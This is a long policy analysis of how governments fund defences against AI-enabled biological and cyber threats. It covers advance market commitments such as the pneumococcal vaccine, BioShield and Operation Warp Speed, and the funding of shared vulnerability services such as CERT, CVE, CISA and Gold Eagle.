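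The buyer also has to make the promise before the company invests. Otherwise, even if the target is clear, a large buyer can wait until the factory is built and then bargain the price down towards the cost of making one more unit. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, built a formal model in which an advance commitment solves this hold-up problem, and found that the best terms depend heavily on how far the product has already been developed.

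### The price that brings a company in

A company will take part if its chance of success, multiplied by the margin it would earn, at least covers its research cost:

p × Q × (P − c) ≥ R

Here p is the chance of success, Q the guaranteed quantity, P the price per unit including the top-up, c the cost of making one unit, and R the cost of the research.

Suppose the research for the invented respirator costs $40 million and has a 50% chance of success. To break even on average, the company must earn a margin of $80 million if the research succeeds, which is $800 on each of 100,000 respirators. If each costs $500 to make, the price must be at least $1,300. If buyers pay $600, the top-up is $700 per respirator, or $70 million in total.

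The funder pays that $70 million only if the research succeeds, so its expected bill is $35 million. A grant to the same company would also have to be about $35 million, since the company could expect to earn the other $5 million from buyers. The two cost the funder the same on average, but they differ in who bears the loss if the research fails.

As with a prize, the longer the company waits to be paid, the higher the price has to be. If it spends its $40 million at the start, is paid five years later and needs a return of 12% a year, the price has to be about $1,910 and the top-up about $131 million.

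The funder also has to guess numbers that the company knows better. If the company puts its chance of success at 40%, it needs a price of $1,500 and will ignore an offer of $1,300. If it puts the chance at 60%, it would accept about $1,170, and the funder overpays by roughly $13 million by offering $1,300. When a product is worth far more than it costs, losing it is much worse than overpaying, so Kremer and colleagues advise funders to offer more than the expected cost. That advice is sound for a vaccine that would save hundreds of thousands of lives, but weaker for a product whose benefit is also a guess, as it is for most defences against attacks that have not happened.

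A high enough price doesn't guarantee fast supply. A company with no competitors could build a small factory, make 5,000 respirators a year and collect the whole $70 million over twenty years. A larger factory would bring in the same money sooner but cost more to build. Kremer and colleagues therefore recommend tying the subsidy to the capacity that a company promises to install.

### Two companies, or a funder that may not pay

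Competition raises the price each company needs. Suppose two companies each spend $40 million, each independently has a 50% chance of success, and they share the sales equally if both succeed. A successful company is then equally likely to get all the sales or half of them, so it expects three quarters of the margin. To keep both companies participating, the total margin has to rise to about $107 million, the price to about $1,567 and the top-up to about $97 million.

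Adding a second company raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 50% to 75%, and raises the funder's expected bill from $35 million to $72.5 million. The funder pays an extra $37.5 million for 25 percentage points, or $150 million per additional success. That may be a good price for a device that would keep hospitals open in a pandemic, but it is a lot for a slightly better mask. A second supplier also helps if one factory breaks down. But if both companies rely on the same filter material, they may well fail together, and the funder gets little for the extra money.

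Doubt about the funder is expensive too. Suppose the company thinks there is only an 80% chance that the government will pay the top-up. If the government doesn't, the company can still sell at $600 and earn $10 million. The top-up, T, now has to satisfy

0.5 × ($10 million + 0.8 × T) = $40 million

which gives $87.5 million. With only a 50% chance of payment, it would be $140 million. A government that always keeps its promises, but is not believed, still has to offer the higher amount. It can save money by depositing the funds with somebody the company trusts and letting an outsider judge the result.

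### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007 the World Health Organization estimated that it killed more than 700,000 children under five a year in developing countries. In the same year Britain, Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for the first advance market commitment. Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, launched it in 2009 for 73 lower-income countries. Gavi's *How it works* sets out the terms:

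| Term | Pneumococcal commitment |
|---|---|
| Standard | A published profile of the vaccine that developing countries needed |
| Judge | An independent assessment committee |
| Quantity | A target of 200 million doses a year, under ten-year contracts |
| Price with top-up | $7.00 a dose for about the first fifth of each maker's doses |
| Price cap | $3.50 a dose, which Gavi and the receiving country share |
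| Custody of the money | The World Bank holds it and pays it out under the agreed terms |

The design dealt with the small-factory problem by linking each company's share of the fund to the supply it promised. A company offering 50 million doses a year, a quarter of the target, could earn a quarter of the fund, or $375 million. Over ten years and two billion doses, the $1.5 billion fund would raise the average price by 75 cents, to $4.25.

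The founders had chosen an easier target than malaria. Christopher Snyder, an economist who advised on the design, explained why in a Statecraft interview, *How to Shape a Market*. Even if a malaria commitment had doubled the chance of a vaccine from 10% to 20%, there would still have been an 80% chance of getting no vaccine, and that failure would have reflected poorly on a new idea. Pneumococcal vaccines were much further along. Wyeth, which Pfizer later bought, already sold one against seven strains, and vaccines that covered the strains common in poor countries were in late trials.

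GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year in 2010 and later promised more. By 2016, 60 of the 73 countries were using the vaccines, and annual supply exceeded 160 million doses, enough for more than 50 million children. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccines had saved 700,000 lives by early 2020. At the starting price, an extra year of healthy life cost about $83, which is very cheap by public health standards.

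The price fell slowly, to $2.90, until a third company qualified. In June 2020 the Serum Institute of India agreed to supply its vaccine at $2 (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically for lower income countries*, 2020).

### How much the commitment caused

These results show that the vaccines were worth buying, but not that the commitment was a good way to buy them. Gavi spent about $3.3 billion on the vaccines on top of the donors' fund, and Snyder remarked that anyone who puts $5 billion into a problem should expect to get something. He thinks companies would probably have developed the newer vaccines anyway, because rich countries paid well for them. The evaluation of the whole programme published by Gavi found no evidence that the commitment had sped up research on vaccines already in development. It concluded that the commitment had encouraged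 makers to put several doses in one vial, which made supply cheaper.

The argument that the advance commitment made a difference rests on supply and uptake. Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with one against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea. Gavi bought the rotavirus vaccine over a similar period without an advance commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. They estimate that 67 million fewer infants would have been immunised at the slower pace.

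This evidence is useful but thin. It compares two vaccines, for diseases that differ in how many children they kill and how keenly governments want to prevent them. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who helped to design the commitment, admit that they lack a valid counterfactual. The Gavi evaluation compared uptake with that of three other vaccines and concluded that the commitment had probably raised coverage, though demand might have been high without it. According to Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation summary*, the consultancy BCG had warned in an earlier evaluation that it was hard to separate the commitment's effect from everything else happening at the time.

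The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) is much more critical. Its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) calculates that $1.238 billion, 82% of the fund, went to Pfizer and GSK, the only suppliers until the end of 2019. The Serum Institute received $75 million. MSF argues that the designers knew too little about production costs and set the price too high. It also reports shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries.

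Both sides have a point about price. Kremer and colleagues reply that a company would need more than its production cost, since it may have a factory to pay for and may fear that richer countries will demand the same discount. They calculate that offering $2 instead of $3.50 would have been a mistake if it carried even a 4% risk that the companies refused, though they say the figure depends on what else the donors could have done with the savings. They also concede that at least one company would probably have taken part for less, because both stayed in at $2.90.

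The shortages are harder to interpret. MSF blames early forecasts that were too low, which led companies to build only enough capacity to meet their contracts. The Gavi evaluation describes the forecasts as structurally too optimistic and says that companies lost confidence in Gavi as a result. Both could be right about different years. Either way, companies decide how large a factory to build based on the funder's forecast, so a funder who promises to subsidise 100,000 respirators needs to know that hospitals want that many.

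### Project BioShield and the VaxGen contract

The American government tried a purchase guarantee for biodefence at about the same time, and its first large contract failed. In late 2001 somebody sent anthrax spores through the post, which made 22 people ill and killed five. Drug companies told Congress that they saw no market for treatments against such attacks. Congress responded by creating Project BioShield and setting aside $5.593 billion for it over ten years. The Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* (2014) explains that the health department could promise to buy a vaccine, drug or similar product (a "medical countermeasure") up to eight years before it was ready. Congress later extended this to ten years.

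In November 2004 the department promised VaxGen, a small Californian company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, or $11.70 a dose. VaxGen had to deliver the first 25 million within two years and would receive nothing until it did. The vaccine had not yet completed the second of its three stages of human trials.

GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007), an investigation by Congress's auditors, found that officials and VaxGen had very different estimates of the vaccine's chance of success. An official put it at 80% to 90%, without using any formal method of assessment, while a senior person at VaxGen put it at 10% to 15%. Industry experts told the auditors that a vaccine at that stage would normally have about a 30% chance and need another five to eight years.

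Under the formula, the contract is worth $700 million or more to VaxGen using the official's odds, but $88 million to $132 million using VaxGen's own odds, before the cost of making any vaccine. Developing a vaccine costs between $500 million and $1.2 billion, according to American drug regulators. A large company with other projects would probably have declined, but VaxGen had few other sources of money and was counting on the government to relax the deadline. Another agency was also paying for VaxGen's earlier development work, so the company was risking less of its own money than the formula assumes. The guaranteed purchase attracted a company that doubted it could deliver, although such contracts are supposed to discourage those companies.

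The standard was also unclear. The department wanted to be able to use the vaccine in an emergency before full approval, but when it signed the contract nobody knew what data the regulator would require for that. The regulator published draft guidance in June 2005 and a final version in July 2007, after the contract had ended. Meanwhile, the vaccine turned out to be unstable. In May 2006 the department gave VaxGen two more years. In November the regulator stopped the next trial from starting, and in December the department cancelled the contract.

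Payment on delivery protected the budget but did less for the public. Miller, in *US cancels anthrax vaccine contract*, reported that the cancellation would probably delay the planned stockpile by at least three years. The agency that paid for the early research had sensibly backed two companies, VaxGen and the British firm Avecia, because vaccines often fail, but the purchase contract backed only one of them.

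### BARDA and the money for BioShield

Congress changed the system in the same month that the contract collapsed. It created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which can fund the expensive middle stage between laboratory research and a finished product. It also allowed BioShield contracts to pay up to half their value for reaching milestones before delivery. The original scheme guaranteed a buyer for a finished product but left companies with the whole risk that the product would fail, and these changes shifted part of that risk to the government.

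Milestone payments mainly shift risk from the company to the funder, with less effect on how much the funder spends. Suppose the hypothetical respirator has an 80% chance of reaching a working prototype, and the funder pays $20 million when it does. The top-up can then fall from $70 million to $38 million while the funder's expected spending stays at $35 million, but the funder loses $20 million if the respirator fails after the prototype stage. A company of VaxGen's size might need the milestone payment to keep its scientists long enough to finish.

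BioShield did better after these changes. *Project Bioshield*, a page from ASPR, the part of the health department that runs the programme, lists 29 projects supported, 23 products added to the national stockpile and 25 products that the regulator has licensed or approved. ASPR is reporting on its own programme, and its figures don't separate the effect of the purchase guarantee from that of BARDA's research money, which many of the same products received.

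The promise of a ten-year fund was kept less well. Over the decade Congress cancelled or moved $2.291 billion of the $5.593 billion, about 41%. Some of it went to related work, including the advanced development that BARDA was set up to support, and much of that was probably worthwhile. But a company that had begun a long project in 2004 because of the fund's size ended up with a much smaller fund to sell to. From 2014 Congress provided money a year at a time, beginning with $255 million. In 2019 it authorised $7.1 billion over ten years, but according to ASPR it has not appropriated that money, so the department can't spend it.

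### Operation Warp Speed

When COVID-19 arrived, the American government combined both kinds of payment on a much larger scale. Operation Warp Speed, announced in May 2020, paid for trials and factories and promised to buy the vaccines. *How to Replicate the Success of Operation Warp Speed* (Robertson and Wu, 2023) traces the money that went to Moderna, a young company that had never brought a product to market. The health department offered up to $483 million for early trials and another $472 million for late ones. It then committed up to $1.5 billion for manufacturing and delivering 100 million doses, or $15 a dose. Push funding for the trials therefore made up almost two fifths of the total.

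Pfizer, by contrast, paid for its own development and accepted only a purchase contract, worth about $2 billion for 100 million doses. Both companies had a vaccine authorised in December 2020, so the comparison doesn't show that either way of paying was better. It is consistent with the idea that a large company can wait to be paid, while a small one may need the money earlier.

The programme also avoided relying on a single supplier. Officials considered four types of vaccine and advanced six candidates across three of them. If each candidate had a 30% chance of success and the chances were independent, there would be an 88% chance that at least one succeeded. The real figure would have been lower, since two vaccines of the same type can fail for the same reason. Companies began large-scale production before their trials finished, and the government accepted that it might have to throw the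 doses away.

Three vaccines from the programme received emergency authorisation. The programme fell well short of its target of 300 million doses by January 2021. Robertson and Wu put the number released within a year at 63 million. The vaccines still arrived years faster than any before them.

Snyder said in the Statecraft interview that purists may not count Operation Warp Speed as an advance market commitment, because the government signed contracts with chosen companies rather than offering the same terms to any company that succeeded. He and his colleagues estimated that a course of COVID vaccine was worth about $6,000 to society, while the most expensive course cost around $60, so haggling over the price would have been foolish. Companies could expect an enormous market without any promise from Washington, and they could build on decades of public research, so the purchase contracts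 probably did more to get factories built early than to get the vaccines invented.

### The mRNA cancellations of 2025

Moderna's and Pfizer's COVID vaccines used mRNA, a molecule that gives cells temporary instructions for making part of a virus so that the immune system learns to recognise it. Designers can adapt such vaccines to a new virus within days, which makes them attractive against an engineered pathogen. In May 2025 the American health department cancelled awards to Moderna worth about $766 million for vaccines against bird flu and other possible pandemic strains. In August it announced that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that mRNA vaccines do not protect well against infections of the upper airways, and said the money would go to other types of vaccine. Many vaccine scientists disputed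 his argument, pointing to the protection that the COVID vaccines gave against severe illness and death.

These cancellations do not quite test purchase guarantees, because no company had delivered a finished vaccine under one and then gone unpaid. Most of the projects were at the research stage, and Moderna's award gave the government a right, but no obligation, to buy the vaccine. American government contracts also normally let the government withdraw when it chooses if it pays the costs incurred so far.

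That probably won't reassure a company much when it is deciding whether to trust the next promise. It will notice that a new administration ended work on a whole technology within a year of taking office, for reasons that had little to do with whether each project was meeting its milestones. It may also remember the shrinking BioShield fund. There is no public measure of how far companies now discount an American promise, but in the invented example, if the company's confidence in being paid fell from 90% to 70%, the top-up would have to rise from about $78 million to $100 million.

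Governments should still be able to cancel in some cases. The department was right to end the VaxGen contract, and should probably have done so sooner. A good contract lists the grounds for cancellation in advance, such as a failed trial or a missed deadline, and requires the funder to compensate the company if the funder withdraws for any other reason. Depositing the money outside the government would help more. The World Bank held the pneumococcal donors' money as a liability on its own books, so a new government in one donor country could not easily take the money back.

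### Respirators and software patches

Advance market commitments suit defences against AI-enabled threats to the extent that a funder can describe in advance what it wants. Clancy and colleagues list them, along with prizes, among the mechanisms for funders that can specify the result but can't tell who will achieve it. A new respirator fits that description, whichever pathogen an attacker chooses. A laboratory can measure how many particles get through the filter, how well the mask seals on different faces and whether it still works after years in storage. Each respirator protects one person, so 100,000 offer roughly ten times the protection of 10,000.

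The main danger is a standard that favours one company. Kremer and colleagues warn that firms with a product close to market have the strongest reason to lobby, and will press for specifications that describe their own design. A funder can reduce this risk by specifying performance rather than materials or shape. Far-ultraviolet lamps would be a harder case for now, because nobody could write a defensible safety standard until the long-term trials are finished.

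Software repairs also look easy to count, so a funder could promise $3,000 for every patch that the maintainers of an important program accept. This would reward trivial repairs over serious ones. If an engineer costs $1,000 a day, a serious flaw that takes six days to repair and test costs $6,000, and the engineer's employer loses $3,000. A trivial flaw that an AI tool fixes in half an hour costs about $60 and earns a profit of $2,940. A fund of $1 million would pay for 333 patches, all of which could be trivial. If each took an hour to check, they would also use up 333 hours of the maintainers' time, which is already in the shortest supply.

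Raising the payment to $7,000 would make serious repairs profitable, but trivial ones even more so. Paying according to severity is better in principle, but people would then compete to have flaws rated as severe, and Claude already gives high ratings far more often than maintainers do. If the decision is left to maintainers, paying them a share gives them a reason to accept too much, while paying them nothing leaves them doing unpaid work for somebody else's reward. In the worst case, a contributor could plant a flaw and later collect the money for removing it.

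Counting patches doesn't measure protection, because one repair to an encryption library may matter more than a thousand to code that no attacker can reach. A funder that wants to use a purchase guarantee for software should therefore look for something closer to a finished product, such as a memory-safe replacement for a named library. If it offers $2 million for one, it could pay $500,000 when the replacement passes tests that the developers haven't seen, and the rest after three large Linux distributors have shipped it to users for a year.

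The distributors would play the role that paying hospitals play for the respirator. They lose users if the replacement is bad, so their decision to keep it is better evidence of its quality than a count of accepted changes. The one-year wait also matters, as Ubuntu showed when it adopted a set of rewritten commands and then held some of them back for months over security problems. The arrangement would still leave out much of what keeps software safe, because nobody can specify undiscovered flaws in advance.

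### Proposals so far

No government appears to have enacted a purchase guarantee aimed specifically at AI-enabled threats. Project BioShield comes closest, but the law limits it to threats that the Department of Homeland Security has formally declared, so it would not cover a pathogen newly designed with an AI model. In 2014 the declared threats were anthrax, smallpox, plague, Ebola and about ten others.

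In *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, Swett and Patel propose that Congress remove this restriction. They also want the health department to look regularly for defences that work against any pathogen, and they complain that none of the government's advanced research programmes covers better respirators, air filters, disinfecting vapours or far-ultraviolet light. Both work for Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit that promotes such technologies, so they are arguing for their own field. Still, a fund that can only buy defences against known threats is badly suited to unknown ones. The list does give officials a reason to refuse a well-connected company with a cure for an unlikely disease. If Congress abolishes it, the department will need another way to set priorities.

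The most detailed recent design comes from defence procurement. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a Stanford think tank, suggests that the Pentagon promise to buy, for example, 10,000 drones at a fixed price from companies that meet modest minimum standards for range, payload, reliability and cost. Better drones would earn higher prices or larger orders. Congress would provide the money in advance, independent auditors would check the tests, and the offer would expire on a set date. During testing, the Pentagon would also tell companies which requirement they were furthest from meeting. Most of this would work for respirators. Paying more for better performance is particularly useful because it lets the funder set a minimum that several companies can reach while still rewarding those that exceed it.

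Actual spending on new protective equipment is much smaller and mostly takes the form of research contracts. In 2026 the British government opened a competition for biosecurity technologies that included protective systems other than drugs. Digital Watch's *UK Defence Innovation opens Biosecurity Frontiers competition with up to £2 million* reports that the government expected to fund five to seven proposals at roughly £100,000 to £500,000 each. That amount could pay for a prototype, but it gives a manufacturer no reason to build a factory.

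A government that wanted to go further would have to choose a target without knowing what each candidate would cost to develop. Snyder suggests making the targets compete for the same money. Every respirator company has a reason to exaggerate its costs if a government announces that it will subsidise a respirator. But if the government announces a $100 million commitment and invites proposals for respirators, air filters and rapid tests, a company that asks for too much may lose the whole commitment to a different defence. Kremer and colleagues also recommend several small commitments over one large one. Some targets may take a decade, but companies could reach others within a few years, which would let them see whether the government pays.

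## Keeping shared cyber defences running

A catalogue of known software flaws stays useful only while somebody keeps adding to it, so it needs continuing funding, unlike a purchase guarantee for respirators, which ends when the supplier delivers the last one. Budgets suit this work badly because governments usually approve money one year at a time, and ministers get more credit for launching a tool than for paying the staff of a decades-old database.

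The success of a service is also hard to measure. The CERT Coordination Center, an American team that has handled reports of computer attacks since 1988, counted 132 incidents in 1989 and 137,529 in 2003. The rise mostly reflected the growth of the internet and of automated attacks, so it was a poor guide to the team's performance. CERT then stopped publishing the count because it no longer meant much. Funders can rarely learn how many attacks a service prevented, but they can find out how long reports wait before someone deals with them.

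A short interruption in funding can do lasting damage. Suppose a service receives 100 reports a week and has the staff to handle 110. Its funding stops for 13 weeks, and 1,300 reports pile up. Half the staff find other jobs in the meantime, and the service takes a year to replace them. Over that year its capacity rises steadily from 55 reports a week to 110, and the backlog grows by another 910, to 2,210. The funder saves three months' budget and some salaries, but the fully staffed service can clear only 10 old reports a week, so the backlog lasts more than four further years.

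### Who pays at each step

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a free software library that hospitals use to display scans. Five things have to happen before the hospitals are safe, and different people pay for each:

| Step | What happens | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The researcher tells the maintainer, or CERT if nobody answers or many products share the flaw | The researcher's employer or an AI company; the American government for CERT |
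| Numbering | An authorised organisation gives the flaw a number in the CVE catalogue | Mostly software companies; the American government for the catalogue itself |
| Ranking | Analysts record how severe the flaw is and which products contain it | The American government and security firms |
| Repair | The maintainer writes, tests and releases a patch | The maintainer, an employer or a grant |
| Installation | Each hospital tests and installs the patch | The hospital |

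If 90% of flaws got through each step in time, only 59% would get through all five. The weakest step deserves the most attention. If the first four steps work 90% of the time and installation only 50%, just 33% of flaws get through all five. Raising installation to 60% would add nearly seven points to that total, while raising reporting from 90% to 100% would add less than four. In practice the steps are not independent, since a well-ranked flaw is more likely to be repaired promptly, but the calculation shows why a funder can improve one service for years and see little change in security.

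### The CERT Coordination Center

In November 1988 a program written by Robert Morris, a graduate student, spread through the early internet and disabled perhaps 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those connected. Some administrators quickly worked out how to stop it but had trouble telling the others, many of whom had disconnected from the network to protect themselves. Within weeks DARPA paid Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute to set up CERT, so that people would know whom to contact in future incidents.

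CERT's most valuable work is probably coordination. When one flaw affects twenty companies' products, somebody has to tell all twenty in confidence and persuade them to release their fixes together. No single company would pay for that on behalf of its rivals. The service's cost is hard to isolate because the government funds CERT as part of a much larger research institute, whose contract it renewed in 2015 for up to $1.73 billion.

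CERT's early record was mixed. Researchers complained that it kept reports of flaws secret while software companies failed to fix them, and in 1993 some of them started a public mailing list, Bugtraq, where they could publish flaws themselves. In 2000 CERT adopted a policy of normally publishing flaws after 45 days, whether or not the company had a fix. The policy cost almost nothing and gave companies a reason to fix flaws quickly.

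### The CVE catalogue

In the 1990s security companies used different names for the same flaw, so a hospital with two security scanners could not easily tell whether they had found one problem or two. In 1999 MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government, published a common list of flaws with 321 entries. Security tools and bulletins around the world now identify flaws by their numbers on this list. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main American civilian cyber agency, pays MITRE to run it.

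*Future of CVE Program in limbo*, published by The Record, reports that about 470 organisations take part in the CVE programme and that they added most of its nearly 23,500 new entries in six months of 2025. American taxpayers paid for 2,264 of these, or 9.6%. CISA's money mainly supports the website and about a dozen analysts. A large voluntary effort therefore depends on a fairly small amount of public funding, and a small failure can waste a great deal of the participants' work.

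In April 2025 MITRE nearly stopped adding to the CVE list of software vulnerabilities. It warned that its contract would expire on 16 April with no renewal in place. The existing list would have stayed online but received no new entries (KrebsOnSecurity, *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database*, 2025). At the last minute CISA used an option in the $57.8 million contract to extend it by 11 months (The Record, *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*). Matt Hartman, then CISA's acting cybersecurity chief, denied any funding problem and blamed contract administration. MITRE's Yosry Barsoum said that CISA had "identified incremental funding", which suggests that money was a factor, though a lapse would have cut off new entries whatever the cause.

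The scare started an argument over who should own the catalogue. Several members of the programme's board set up a charity, the CVE Foundation, and proposed that it run the catalogue with support from CISA and others. CISA objected that private owners would have conflicts of interest, because software companies can lose sales when they disclose flaws. That is a good argument against ownership by a software company but a weaker one against a charity backed by several governments, though each government would be tempted to leave the funding to the others.

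Other organisations prepared substitutes. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, launched a vulnerability database, and VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the system stopped issuing them. These are useful backups, but if they grew into rival lists with their own numbers, hospitals would again have to check whether two names referred to the same flaw.

CVE's funding now looks safer. The CVE Board's January minutes (2026) record "no funding cliff in March". CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract, and that CISA seems to have moved the programme to a protected line in its budget. Pete Allor, a board member, said the programme had previously competed for leftover money. But this account rests on Allor's understanding and unnamed sources, one of whom called the deal "a mystery contract with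 a mystery number". MITRE has refused to show the contract even to the board. In June, DiMolfetta's *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (2026) reported a plan to write CISA's role into law through the 2027 defence bill. That would make it harder for CISA to abandon CVE, though Congress would still have to provide the money.

The workload has grown more than the funding. CVE expected to list about 45,000 flaws in 2025. By mid-November 2026 the year's total had passed 100,000, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* describes AI tools as flooding the catalogue and drastically lowering the quality of its data. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* that CISA set out a plan in September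 to improve that quality. Because a fixed budget suits such growth poorly, a contract could pay a base amount to keep the service open plus a sum that rises with the number of entries, provided that the extra payment depends on accuracy as well as volume.

### Cuts at CISA

CISA supports both CERT's coordination work and CVE, so problems at CISA affect several steps at once. In the first months of President Trump's second term, roughly 1,000 people left the agency, nearly a third of its staff. About 600 of them took a second offer of voluntary redundancy, and almost all the senior officials left, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. The White House then proposed a 2026 budget that would have cut CISA from 3,732 posts to 2,649. Officials who wanted a smaller agency argued that it had drifted into censorship through its work on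 misinformation.

The agency stopped funding outside election-security programmes and largely ended its help for state and local election officials. In September 2025 it also ended its agreement with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which had given state and local governments free warnings and support. The centre moved to paid membership, which turned a service that had been close to a public good into a club good. Many of the towns that needed the service most probably had the least money to pay for it.

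On 2 June 2026 the president signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security. It directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, working with CISA, the Pentagon and willing companies. The White House announced the clearinghouse on 14 July. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* describes it as the first practical step under the order's cybersecurity plans.

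### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle is meant to stop many people from searching the same software and sending maintainers the same reports. Anyone can submit a flaw through VINCE, which the government operates with CERT's parent institute. Software helps check that each report is valid and not a duplicate. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, reports that meet the standard become cases in VINCE, and CISA presents Gold Eagle as a supplement to private efforts.

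The clearinghouse has no announced budget. The White House (2026) said it would use "the existing authorities and resources of the federal government". The clearinghouse also has no power to make anyone report or repair a flaw. Mondaq's *The White House's "Gold Eagle" Cybersecurity Initiative* contrasts it with a binding CISA directive that gives federal agencies as little as three days to fix the most dangerous flaws. That directive does not bind private hospitals or volunteer maintainers.

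Even voluntary cooperation had an uncertain legal basis. Companies that share information about threats rely on a 2015 law to protect them from lawsuits. Cybersecurity Dive reported at the launch that Congress had extended the law only to the end of September 2026. A company deciding in July whether to join could therefore count on 11 weeks of protection. The administration wanted a ten-year extension.

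Critics mainly doubt that another channel for reporting software flaws will help. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding-security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that private companies were already doing the job and that the government should rebuild CISA instead. The Linux Foundation's Akrites, Chainguard's Athena and IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell all coordinate repairs to open-source software. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, warned that CERT could not afford enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. She added that a central store of unrepaired flaws would be an obvious target for foreign hackers.

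Some of these critics work for companies that compete with a public service, but their point about staff is easy to check with rough numbers. If a tenth of the 100,000 flaws listed in 2026 passed through VINCE, and each took an analyst four hours, the work would take 40,000 hours, or about 22 full-time jobs. AI may shorten the work, while false and duplicate reports would add to it. An organisation told to manage with existing resources would have to move those staff from other work.

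The case for Gold Eagle is stronger later in the process. The government knows which industries foreign spies and criminals are attacking, so it can tell operators which patches to install first. The clearinghouse could also publicise repairs that users have written for old software versions, which would help in cases like PHP's. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, supported this role although his company runs a rival scheme. Moussouris advised the government to record a baseline at the start, because otherwise nobody would know whether the clearinghouse had helped.

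The administration meanwhile began to reverse the cuts. In June the homeland security secretary said that CISA probably needed about 600 more people and that hiring them could take a year. By September about 250 candidates were waiting for security clearance. In November the White House announced that CISA had waived its hiring limits, added more than 200 staff in essential roles and expected over 400 more in the coming months. If all of them arrive, the agency will have replaced roughly 600 of the 1,000 staff it lost early in 2025. New staff will not bring back their predecessors' working relationships with companies and local governments, and some experienced people may not want to return after officials publicly criticised the agency.

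### Paying for repairs in Germany

America's main public services work on reporting, numbering and ranking software flaws. Germany has put public money into repairing them. Its Sovereign Tech Fund began in October 2022 with money from the economics ministry and became part of the Sovereign Tech Agency two years later. By then it had committed about €23 million to some 60 open-source technologies, an average of just under €400,000 each. GNOME, a desktop system for Linux, received €1 million, and the PHP Foundation received €205,000.

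The agency mostly commissions agreed pieces of work, such as better tests or the replacement of an old component, and pays as the developers finish them. This is safer for a public body than an open-ended gift, but it suits known jobs better than unforeseen repairs, like the one that stalled after the PHP audit. A newer fellowship pays individual maintainers for their continuing work, which comes closer to covering such repairs.

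The agency can list what its contractors delivered, but that doesn't establish how much safer users became. No controlled study has compared the projects it funded with similar ones it turned away. Such a study would be fairly cheap. If the agency received 40 equally good applications and could afford 20, it could choose by lottery and compare how quickly the funded and unfunded projects repaired flaws over the next three years.

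The EU plans to try something similar with less money. Under the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ENISA is to match important open-source projects with sponsors, who would lend maintainers skilled people, AI models or tools. The Commission scheduled a first pilot for the end of 2026. Skilled people would be welcome if they stayed long enough to learn the code, but an engineer lent for a month may take up more of a maintainer's time than they save.

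### The EU Cybersecurity Reserve

The EU Cybersecurity Reserve pays for help after an attack. Under a law that took effect in 2025, private security companies are on call to help national authorities, EU institutions and some partner countries with serious incidents. The Commission gave ENISA €36 million over three years to run the reserve. Split among the 27 member states, that is about €444,000 each per year. If an expert costs €1,500 a day, each country could have one for about 300 days a year. That is enough for a few bad incidents but far too little for a national emergency.

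A shared reserve is useful because most countries will not need it in the same week, so dividing the money equally among them would defeat its purpose. Like insurance, the reserve can fall short when many members need help at once. If one flaw in widely used software lets attackers into hospitals in ten countries at the same time, all ten will ask for the same responders. AI makes such attacks more likely, because attackers can use it to adapt one method to many targets quickly.

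Reserves also look wasteful in quiet years. The EU lets countries convert unused response time into preparation, and the Commission now encourages them to use it for scanning for flaws, automated tests of their defences and advice on patching. This keeps the companies busy and gives taxpayers something visible. But a country that has converted its hours by October may need them for an incident in December, and scanning adds to a backlog of known flaws that many organisations already can't clear. The reserve is too new for good evidence on its results.

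### Active Cyber Defence in Britain

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has run free defences on a large scale since about 2017 under the name Active Cyber Defence. One service finds websites that imitate British government departments and asks their hosting companies to remove them. Another, Protective DNS, stops public-sector computers from connecting to addresses known to be malicious. Web Check and Mail Check looked for weaknesses in organisations' websites and email settings. These services shift work from thousands of organisations to one central team, and most users have to do almost nothing.

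Ian Levy, the NCSC's technical director, reported in *Active Cyber Defence – One Year On* (2018) that the median time a site imitating the British government stayed up had fallen from 42 hours to 10. If such sites caught victims at a steady rate, the change would spare about three quarters of them. The true reduction is probably smaller, because many people click on a fraudulent link soon after it arrives.

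The National Audit Office's *Progress of the 2016–2021 National Cyber Security Programme* (2019) reported that the share of the world's phishing sites hosted in Britain had fallen from 5.3% to 2.2% in two years. Some criminals may have moved to hosts abroad, where they could still defraud British people. The removal times are better evidence because the NCSC pursued sites imitating the government wherever they were hosted. Neither figure measures how much money victims lost.

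*UK Active Cyber Defence* (Tim Stevens and colleagues, King's College London, 2019) judged the services a public good and recommended extending them beyond the public sector. Much of the available evidence came from the NCSC itself, so the report is more useful on how the services could spread than on how much harm they had prevented.

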